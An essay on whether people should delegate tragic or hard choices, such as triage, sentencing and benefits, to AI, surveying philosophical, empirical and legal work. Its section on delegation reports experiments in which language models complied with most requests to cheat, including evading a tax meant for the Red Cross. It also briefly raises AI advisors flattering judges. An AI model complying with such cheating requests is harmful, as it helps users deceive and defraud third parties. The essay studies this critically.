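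The third reply treats all tragic choices as hard choices. Danaher says that tragic choices have no obviously correct answer, which is why he thinks blame is unfair. But a choice can be tragic even when one option is clearly best. If one of the doctor's two patients is far more likely to survive and she picks the other because he plays golf with her, she should answer for that choice. The reply is more convincing when neither option is better, but even then people can fairly blame a decision-maker who was biased or careless.

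Dishonest people might also exploit the gap. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when people obscure their own responsibility by having a technology act for them and using it to deflect demands for an explanation. Danaher discusses their example of Facebook, whose software had offered advertisers antisemitic categories of users to target. The company promised changes but pointed to the complexity of its system, although it controlled that system and profited from the advertisements. Danaher replies that laundering matters only where someone ought to be responsible, and that institutions should openly debate whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it. That safeguard relies on institutions that stand to benefit from calling their choices tragic.

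The last criticism is that machines make the burden heavier. The American risk score COMPAS estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The debate that followed drew attention to the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved between standards of fairness. A judge can be vague about that conflict, but people who write software have to decide which standard to compromise. Some defenders of algorithms see this as a benefit.

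Danaher concedes that designs which spell out the trade-offs make people more responsible. He replies that engineers can also build systems that don't reveal how they combine many considerations, and that this opacity may be desirable for tragic choices. But opacity conflicts with his condition that people should be confident that the machine considers the moral trade-offs. A hospital could show the weights to independent auditors and hide them from the doctors, but then the auditors would have to approve the sacrifices.

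He accepts that choosing between the three strategies is itself tragic, since each gives up something of value, and calls this a "meta-tragedy".

### Lotteries, juries and formulas

Societies looked for ways to hide such sacrifices long before computers. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how societies distribute goods that people may die without. They separated the first-order decision about how much of a good to provide from the second-order decision about who gets it. A society could often save more people by spending more, so the shortage is partly its own choice. It therefore looks for an allocation method that makes the deaths seem like misfortunes.

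Each method of making tragic choices works for a while. A lottery treats everyone alike, but people object when it gives a kidney to a man with a month to live instead of a young mother. A jury of ordinary citizens can consider each person's circumstances and disband without giving reasons, but people eventually notice whom juries favour. A formula is consistent, but people object to it once they see what it counts. The society then changes to another method, which may seem better mainly because people cannot yet see what it sacrifices.

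Dialysis in Seattle followed this pattern. In the early 1960s the city had far fewer dialysis places than patients who needed them, and an anonymous committee made up mostly of lay people chose who would be treated. It considered income, dependants and church attendance, among other things. Life magazine described the committee's work in 1962, and critics objected to rating people by their social worth. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to almost everyone with kidney failure. That changed the first-order decision about how much treatment to provide, and so greatly reduced the need to choose between patients.

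An opaque AI system would be another method of this kind, giving no reasons, like a jury, and working the same way everywhere, like a formula. It might lose its effectiveness sooner than a jury, because it leaves records. ProPublica's reporters could compare thousands of COMPAS scores with what the defendants later did, whereas a jury's deliberations normally remain secret.

Hiding tragic choices behind machines could also do harm while it lasted. If nobody sees who was denied treatment or feels responsible for it, there is less pressure to buy more dialysis machines. Danaher treats the distress of the people who choose as a harm to reduce, but that distress can also lead them to demand more resources. Records of the patients turned away could create the same pressure, but they would also make the tragedy visible again.

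### Someone to address

Danaher is mainly concerned with the people who decide, while Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) is concerned with the people they decide about. She considers relationships that already carry duties, such as doctor and patient or judge and defendant. In her view, someone who faces life in prison, or whose insurer refuses a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for that particular life. To decide with that appreciation is to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. Failing to do so denies them recognition respect, the respect owed to anyone simply as a person.

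Her objection applies even if the machine always agrees with human experts, so making the machine more accurate would not resolve it. It also applies when no one has made a mistake, which separates it from the usual debate about responsibility gaps. She adds that people who outsource such decisions degrade their own dignity by giving up responsibility for themselves and their society.

Danaher wants to relieve the doctor of a burden that is close to what Susienka thinks the patient is owed. If Tessman is right that each patient has a claim that nothing can replace, Danaher's own premises support Susienka's view. The patient who loses the ventilator has a claim against someone, and his family may want to ask that person why he lost it. A machine can supply reasons, but under Danaher's proposal the family might find that nobody regards the decision as their own.

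Danaher could answer that a human decision often gives families less than Susienka describes. A committee that spends four minutes on a file and sends a form letter has not carried much of the burden of the choice. Susienka's argument is therefore more convincing where the decision-maker meets the person affected than in large public programmes, where nobody may have met that person even before the software was introduced.

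Some writers would spread responsibility more widely instead of allowing gaps in it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* adapts Danaher's term "responsibilisation" to propose shared responsibilisation, in which people take on responsibility for outcomes together. It extends the idea to choices that are not tragic but must be made without being able to know enough, such as those of a radiologist who defers to an AI system. Sharing responsibility may lighten each person's burden, but it could also let each of them assume that someone else will speak to the patient's family.

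Another drawback is the loss of moral skill, which Danaher acknowledges. He thinks people can avoid it by delegating only some choices. But delegation may require the very skill that people lose. A doctor who has never had to choose between two patients is ill-prepared to judge whether a program chooses well, or to take over when the network fails.

### Wrongdoing without tragedy

Danaher's argument covers only choices that are tragic and weigh on someone's mind. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) drop both conditions in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They imagine a government that can let either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial help. The officials and the system would make the same kinds of mistakes equally often. A wrongly refused applicant goes without money in either case, but no one is responsible for the wrong if the AI system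 made the decision.

Being responsible for a wrong is bad for the official because it can lead to blame, punishment and a guilty conscience. More controversially, Mainz and colleagues think it is also bad for the official in itself. Suppose your daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who only defended herself, and nobody will ever find out who the attacker was. You should still hope that it wasn't Anna, even though the answer won't affect what happens to her.

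Mainz and colleagues use the example of two racist recruiters to separate their view from Danaher's. One enjoys rejecting black applicants and the other does it out of habit. Neither faces a dilemma or feels any burden, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them with a machine. Mainz and colleagues think replacing them would be good even for the recruiters, because doing wrong makes their own lives worse.

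One objection is that officials would also lose the chance to do right. In reply, Mainz and colleagues count each right decision as +10 and each wrong one as −10. Officials who are right in 4 cases out of 10 then average −2 per decision, while a machine for which nobody is responsible scores 0. But officials who are right in 9 cases out of 10 average +8, so by this scoring it is better to keep them. Mainz and colleagues also argue that doing wrong can matter more than doing right. If a wrong decision counts ten times as much as a right one, officials have to be right more than about 91 per cent of the time to average above zero.

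The story of the fight gives their argument less support than it needs, because a parent hopes that Anna behaved well, not that she never had the chance to behave badly. They also consider the objection that taking work away from doctors for their own good is paternalistic. They reply that they have identified only one reason for automation, which other reasons may outweigh.

### What people ask machines to do

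Experiments can test whether people behave worse when they delegate. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed 597 participants ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so a false six earned more than an honest two. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others gave instructions to a simple program:

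| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95 per cent |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75 per cent |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50 per cent |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15 per cent |

The results were almost the same in a second study, where participants could choose whether to delegate. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone setting it at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers themselves. The researchers' explanation is that the dial let people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat.

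Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. By their own account, the writers requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not clearly request more of it from machines. When told to cheat fully, however, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent of the time, while about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although they lost money by it.

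The researchers repeated the experiment with a task in which participants could evade a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60 per cent of the requests to cheat fully. People complied with about 25 to 40 per cent across the two tasks. Warnings made the models more honest, and the most effective one was an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, added to the user's message. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may refuse more often.

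The experiments do not test tragic choices. The participants knew what honesty required and could earn money by ignoring it, whereas a doctor with one ventilator may want only to do the right thing. The experiments are more relevant to the worry about laundering. A hospital manager under pressure to save money could move a dial towards "efficiency" without ever writing down which patients should lose. Danaher recommends opacity for some tragic choices, and a similar vagueness seems to have made cheating easier in the experiments.

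The human agents' refusals also show a drawback of delegating to machines. Köbis and colleagues expected people to refuse more often because people, unlike machines, bear a moral burden when they cheat. The discomfort that Danaher wants to spare people can therefore protect others, since a nurse who hates what her manager asks of her may refuse to do it.

Delegation can have similar effects when no machine is involved. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people chose human agents to divide money for them. They tended to choose the agents who gave least, and donations fell. But the paper's own experiment found that artificial agents could encourage cooperation in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation therefore depends on the task and on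 how people give instructions.

### Whether people accept machine decisions

Danaher's proposal also requires the public to let machines decide. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants generally preferred that people make these decisions, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They objected even when the machine's decision turned out well. The aversion weakened somewhat when the machine was limited to giving advice, or was described as more expert or better able to feel.

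Later studies suggest that language models have only partly changed this picture. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of a New York Times ethics columnist. But *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that people still trusted human advisers more and expected artificial ones to be more utilitarian. That expectation could be a particular problem in triage, where a family may already suspect that the hospital is only counting years of life.

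People are more relaxed about delegating to machines in practice than their stated preferences might suggest. In economic games described in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed 41 per cent of their decisions to a language model when their partners could not tell whether they had done so. They also did not punish others for delegating openly. Their generosity and cooperation averaged 0.53 on the researchers' index when a partner had chosen to delegate and 0.55 when the model had taken over at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these games involved small sums of money, not life-and-death decisions such as whether to keep a parent on a ventilator.

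For now, public opinion limits what Danaher's proposal can achieve. People seem most comfortable with a machine that advises, but a doctor who receives advice still has to choose between her patients, and may feel worse if she overrules the machine and a patient dies. Opinion may change as people get used to machines, and it does not settle whether delegation is right.

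## Whether an algorithm can hold the office of decision-maker

In many courts a clerk drafts the judge's opinion. A program could do this work, but it is much less clear that a program could be the judge. If a judge reads the clerk's draft and signs it unchanged, the clerk has produced the decision, but it becomes a ruling only when the judge signs, and the losing side appeals against the judge's ruling. People's preference for machines that only advise suggests that many would accept a program in the clerk's role.

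### What an office adds to a decision

An office gives its holder authority, so other people have to act on her decisions even if they think she is mistaken. It usually brings a duty to give reasons. The holder is also answerable for her decisions, so someone can question, discipline or remove her. She also has a certain standing towards the people she decides about. A judge and a defendant, for example, are normally fellow citizens under the same law.

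Some offices lack one of these features. Jurors in English and American criminal trials, for example, can convict a defendant without giving reasons. Authority is the easiest of the four to give to a machine, because a legislature could do it by passing a law. A system that sends out parking fines automatically already comes close to having it. The other three are harder, and anyone who wants machines in office has to show either that machines can have them or that they don't matter.

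### The case for machines

The most direct argument says that they don't matter, or matter only as means to good decisions:

1. Societies create offices to get good decisions, and have no other reason to want people in them.
2. In some offices, a machine would decide better and more consistently than the people available.
3. Therefore a machine should hold those offices.

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls arguments of this kind "Better Decision Arguments" and takes the legal scholar Aziz Huq as the main example. Huq turns each principle that seems to call for a human decision into a standard that a machine could meet. He argues that people are biased too, and that the remedy for a biased program is to correct it. An official can treat an applicant as a number just as easily as software can. A quick automated answer may even show an applicant more respect than a human answer that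 takes a long time.

The best-known failures of automated decisions seem to count against letting an algorithm hold the office of decision-maker. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, who lost federal housing assistance until a conscientious employee looked at her file. An algorithm halved Tammy Dobbs's medical assistance because it ignored one of her health conditions, and only a lawsuit revealed the mistake. Huq replies that human review corrects one case, while fixing the program helps everyone who applies afterwards.

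Consistency supports the second premise too. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between decisions "noise", as when two judges give the same offender different sentences. Designers can make a program return the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. Human judges are less consistent. Spamann and Klöhn found that legally irrelevant details about a defendant affected judges' rulings.

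Evidence can settle the second premise for each office separately. The most interesting objections are to the first premise, because they would apply even if machines decided better than people.

### Weizenbaum's refusal

In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them.

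Joseph Weizenbaum reported that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum objected that even if a computer reached the correct verdict, it would do so on a basis that nobody should accept, because it has not lived a human life. He thought that even an American judge, however fair and intelligent, could not sit in a Japanese family court.

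Since Weizenbaum grants that the machine may be right, building better machines would not refute him. But his comparison with the American judge is a problem for his argument, because what disqualifies her is something she could learn. After thirty years in Japan, she might do the job well. A language model has learned from more Japanese writing than any judge could read. Weizenbaum would presumably answer that reading about family life is different from having a family, but he would need to explain why the people in the case should care about that difference if the verdict is correct. He also needs to say which decisions the prohibition covers, since few people want a human being to think about every parking fine.

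### Judges who can be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. They expect arguments based on human accuracy to weaken as machines improve, so they offer one that doesn't depend on accuracy. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be the defendant, with people like the man she is convicting on the jury. That possibility, which a program will never face, makes the verdict something citizens do to one another as equals.

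This is a different requirement from pity. A juror who feels nothing for the defendant still meets it, because the criminal law applies to her as well. A machine that could suffer would not meet it unless courts could also try the machine. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept this and say courts will be ready for robot jurors when they have robot defendants.

Requiring strict role reversal would disqualify too many judges. An immigration judge who is a citizen can order a foreigner's deportation but can never be deported herself. An adult who sentences a fifteen-year-old can no longer be tried in a youth court. Unless all these judges lack legitimacy, which is hard to believe, it must be enough for a judge to live under the same legal system as the people she judges.

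But the looser version doesn't exclude machines. The legislators who adopt a sentencing program and the engineers who write it live under the same laws as everyone else, and if one of them stole a car, the program would sentence him too. To exclude machines, defenders of role reversal have to say that the judge's own exposure to the law matters at the moment of judging, when she has a particular person in front of her. That is plausible for a jury trial, but less so for an official who handles sixty tax returns a day and never meets a taxpayer.

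### Procedure and participation

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, also thinks that some procedures matter apart from their results. Accuracy may be all that counts when a doctor or a program diagnoses cancer. But in sentencing, he thinks a robot judge would sacrifice "reciprocity among fellow citizens", even if its sentences were less biased than a human judge's, because it has no share in human solidarity and nobody can hold it accountable as they can a human judge.

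The contrast is persuasive partly because a diagnosis is a finding of fact, whereas a criminal sentence is something a community does to one of its members. Allocating a ventilator involves both, since someone must estimate each patient's chance of survival and then decide who goes without. The estimate is like a diagnosis, and Tasioulas's argument is no reason to keep software out of it, but the decision is more like sentencing.

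Tasioulas also doubts that there is always a best decision for a machine to find. He objects that Kahneman and his co-authors treat bail decisions mainly as predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. A bail judge also has to consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the accused's dependants. If these considerations leave several reasonable decisions, none of them best, some of the variation between judges is not a fault. Tasioulas adds that leaving such choices to people may preserve a valuable kind of autonomy, because people develop their characters by choosing between reasonable options.

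That is a good reason for the lawyer with the clarinet to choose her own career, but a poor reason for a defendant to want a human judge. Suppose four years and six years are both reasonable sentences for a burglary, and neither is better. A man who gets six years spends two extra years in prison because of which judge the court assigned him, and the chance for her to develop her character is no consolation to him. Tasioulas accepts that treating like cases alike is a competing demand, and says there may be no single right balance between the two.

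His more general argument about participation is that people live well by engaging successfully in worthwhile activities, and that taking part in politics also affirms their status as free and equal citizens. He rejects the idea that well-being is an end state, such as pleasure, that a government could supply by putting a happiness drug in the water. He cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. In his view, those Europeans would be giving up some of their part in governing themselves, even if the machines passed better laws.

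This is a strong argument for keeping people in parliaments and on juries. It has less force for a benefits claim, where the claimant already participates only by filling in a form. As a citizen, she does have an interest in helping to decide what rules the benefits office applies, and software makes that more important because one set of rules then governs every claim.

### Reasons that did not decide the case

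The duty to give reasons seems to favour human judges more clearly. Many AI systems are too complicated for anyone to trace how they reached a result. Someone facing prison wants what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify the decision are also the ones that produced it.

Cox argues that a conscientious human judge often cannot provide one either. In an invented case, Primo sues Turner, who injured him to save other people. Judge Mann is torn between a legal theory that entitles Primo to damages because Turner used him as a mere means and another that makes public necessity a complete defence. Mann is equally confident in both theories, and the ruling required by either one is an obvious and serious mistake according to the other.

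Cox thinks it is rational for Mann to toss a coin, but irrational for him to admit it in his opinion. Mann doesn't know which theory is correct, but he knows that both reject a coin toss as grounds for a ruling. An opinion that mentioned the coin would certainly be wrong, while one that confidently stated either theory would have an even chance of being right. Mann therefore publishes reasons that did not decide the case. Cox argues that the same thing happens with more sophisticated ways of handling uncertainty, and that judges who respond rationally to uncertainty will often have to conceal it.

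If Cox is right, nobody can argue that only people give aligned explanations. Cox's argument does less damage to the duty to give reasons, because giving reasons does more than report what caused a ruling. Once Mann has published an opinion in Turner's favour, lawyers can quote it in the next case and a higher court can reject it. If he rules the other way in a similar case a month later, he will have to explain why. A program's written reasons could bind it in the same way, but only if someone made sure that its later rulings followed them.

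Uncertainty about what is right also causes trouble for the case for machines. Huq claims that people have a right to the better decision, whoever makes it, and Cox answers that we often don't know which decision would be better. This uncertainty is more than disagreement between people, since a judge sitting alone can be unsure. It would also remain if we solved the technical problem of making a machine do what we want, because the car's owner may not know what she wants it to do when every path will hurt somebody.

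Even if designers have to choose some theory of what judges should do, Cox argues that programming a robot judge with the most plausible one is a mistake by their own standards. Suppose they have 51 per cent confidence in a theory that allows either side to win a certain case, and 49 per cent in a rival that requires a ruling for the plaintiff. A robot judge that follows the favoured theory might rule for the defendant, although a ruling for the plaintiff would be right under both theories.

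Ignoring the rival theory also means ignoring how serious each mistake would be. Suppose the designers are 90 per cent confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, and 10 per cent confident in one on which ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. If a minor mistake counts as 1 and a huge one as 100, the expected loss is 10 (10 per cent of 100) from ruling for the defendant and 0.9 (90 per cent of 1) from ruling for the plaintiff. The robot with only the 90 per cent theory built in would still rule for the defendant.

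That calculation works only if both theories measure mistakes on the same scale. Cox admits that they often don't, and that nobody has solved this problem for people or machines. But a machine can do the arithmetic as well as a judge can, so the criticism applies only to machines with one theory built in. Cox welcomes research on systems that start out unsure of people's objectives, act cautiously and ask questions. Such a system might help a judge see where her own principles conflict, though Cox worries that it could also make her overconfident by flattering her.

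### Where the choice is made

Before a program scores its first defendant, people have decided what it is for, which data to train it on and what its outputs mean. A risk score of 7 out of 10 doesn't mean "keep this man in jail" until someone decides that 7 is high enough. Another rule could set that threshold, but as Kant observed, someone must then judge whether the rule fits the case, and there can't be an endless series of rules for applying rules. Calculation therefore cannot replace human judgement altogether, but it can make that judgement hard to see. Hannah Arendt wrote of the officials who planned the Vietnam War that they "did not judge; they calculated". Perhaps they had already judged when they chose what to count, and the percentages hid this from them.

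Both sides can use this point, and Huq uses it to defend machines. If every program already contains human judgement, he argues, people who demand a human decision can only be demanding one at a particular time, after the program has handled someone's case. That calculation depends on judgement does not explain why that time is so important. A program can also contain very little judgement about the case at hand. The engineers who set a self-driving car's weights have at least thought about safety and speed, but when a judge consults a language model, nobody may ever have thought about the question.

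How much people decide at once can even change the result. Cox mentions a paradox that arises on courts with several judges. In a standard example, a defendant has to pay only if there was a valid contract and he broke it:

| Judge | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Should he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

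The defendant has to pay if the court votes on each issue, but not if it votes on the case as a whole, even though every judge holds the same views in both votes.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, finds a similar effect when machines take over choices that individuals used to make. Because present-day machines cannot bear responsibility themselves, she treats them as moral proxies that decide on someone's behalf. It is often unclear whose proxy a machine is. A self-driving car might act for its owner, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of cars. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem and shows that it matters even if everyone agrees on how good or bad each outcome would be.

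In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves more people on average, 1.5 against 1. Thoma expects that many human coordinators would still choose the certain rescue, and she considers this neither irrational nor immoral. A machine that maximises the expected number of lives saved has to gamble, even if the chance of saving three falls to 34 per cent, because the average is still 1.02.

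But suppose the designers have to settle a hundred such cases at once, all in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average. Thoma calculates that the chance of saving fewer than 100 by gambling is below 0.5 per cent, so caution looks indefensible from the designers' position.

Thoma's driving example has the same structure. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. She thinks many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. In 100,000 such situations, cars that stay would kill about 300 people and cars that change lanes about 200.

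The results depend on having many cases with independent outcomes. A rescue centre that expects only two such choices has a 25 per cent chance of saving nobody if it gambles both times, so its managers are in much the same position as a human coordinator. Yet machines are usually built to maximise an expected score, which adopts the designers' position whether or not these conditions hold.

Thoma does not say which position is right, because both have drawbacks. If machines imitate cautious individuals, more people will almost certainly die. If machines follow the designers, governments and companies will control choices they used to leave to individuals, and a car's owner may have to accept a gamble she would have refused. It is also hard to say that designers and owners share responsibility, since each can fairly object to answering for a choice that made sense only from the other's position.

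Deciding one case is a different job from setting a policy for a hundred thousand. When software replaces a rescue coordinator, much of her role as decision-maker passes to whoever sets the policy rather than to the software. This happened with donated livers when policymakers decided how much distance should count.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz also argue that hard choices are made during design. Mathematics alone cannot settle what it means for a system to be safe, they write, so developers commit themselves to contestable values as they build it. They want the people affected to be able to deliberate about these commitments and object to them. This would make the policy-setter answerable in some of the ways a judge is. It works better for a hospital, where patients and staff can attend a meeting, than for a self-driving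 car, because nobody knows in advance who will step into the road.

### Handing hard choices back to people

Some technologists would let machines inform human decisions but never make them. Chang thinks nobody could enforce such a ban worldwide, and it comes too late because banks' algorithms already decide who qualifies for a mortgage. She would rather let machines make decisions and make them safer by putting a "human in the loop". Some autonomous weapons already require a person to launch them or allow a person to abort their attack, and some learning systems watch or question people to find out what they want. Chang would bring people in when the machine faces a hard choice.

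*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her project, which she leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes. In one example, an employer gives the system its hiring criteria, and the system compares applicants in the ordinary way until it finds two who are on a par. It then flags the choice for the hiring committee, which works out which values matter most in this situation. The committee's answer settles the choice and changes the algorithm from then on. The team is also building a prototype app to take people through hard personal choices. The project lasts one year and uses simplified "toy" models, so it cannot yet show how well the method would work in a real office.

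The design leaves the flagged cases with people who can explain their decisions and answer for them. It is less clear whether the algorithm should apply those decisions to later cases. Suppose that on Monday the committee commits to experience over originality. If the algorithm applies that commitment on Tuesday, it may not flag a similar pair, and an original candidate will lose because of a rule that nobody reconsidered with her in mind. If it doesn't, the committee will face the same question again and may decide differently, which is unfair to Monday's loser.

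Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, draws on Chang to argue that people should keep hard choices because these have no correct answer to find. People who face one are "not detectives but authors", and if they delegate it they lose a chance to shape who they are. Kozlovski rejects two other tests for which decisions people should keep. One is importance, since we already let software trade stocks and drive cars. The other is whether a decision is personal, because if there were a correct answer about which job would suit you best, it would be absurd to ignore it. Kozlovski applies the argument to companies and whole societies as well, for instance when a society decides whether to put its worst-off members first.

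A society can write its own story in this way when its parliament debates health spending. A single benefits officer does not write that story, and she shouldn't use a stranger's claim to express who she is. Kozlovski's argument therefore supports giving hard public choices to people with the authority to commit everyone else, but not to whichever official handles the case.

Machines cannot hand every hard choice back to people, as Wang pointed out about self-driving cars. If a car chose its path ten times a second and only one choice in a thousand were hard, it would still face 36 hard choices an hour, and most would be over before the passenger could read the question. Handing back many hard choices is easier when they are not urgent. If a benefits agency handled a million claims a year and found 1 per cent of them hard, people would have to decide 10,000 cases. That would be expensive,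 but courts and tribunals already work on that scale.

When there is no time to ask, people have to choose a policy in advance. Cox thinks this suits driving, because human drivers use rules too, such as not swerving for squirrels. A car with that rule may do badly when it meets a kangaroo, yet it could still be safer overall than a human driver who swerves for squirrels. Courts are different because part of their job is to take on hard cases as they arise, and they usually have time to do it.

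### Laws that reserve decisions to people

Some laws already require a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

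The reach of Article 22 depends largely on the word "solely". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on whatever the score implies. Britain kept the article when it left the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations automate most such decisions if they inform the people affected and allow them to contest the result and ask for human intervention.

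Cox notes that a right to a human decision may exist in law even if its moral basis fails, and cites the EU's AI Act of 2024. The act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble guides courts in interpreting the law but does not create duties by itself.

European data protection authorities advise that human involvement counts under Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A judge who reads her clerk's draft and could reject it meets that standard, even if she signs it unchanged. An official who has thirty seconds for each file and must justify every disagreement with the software probably does not.
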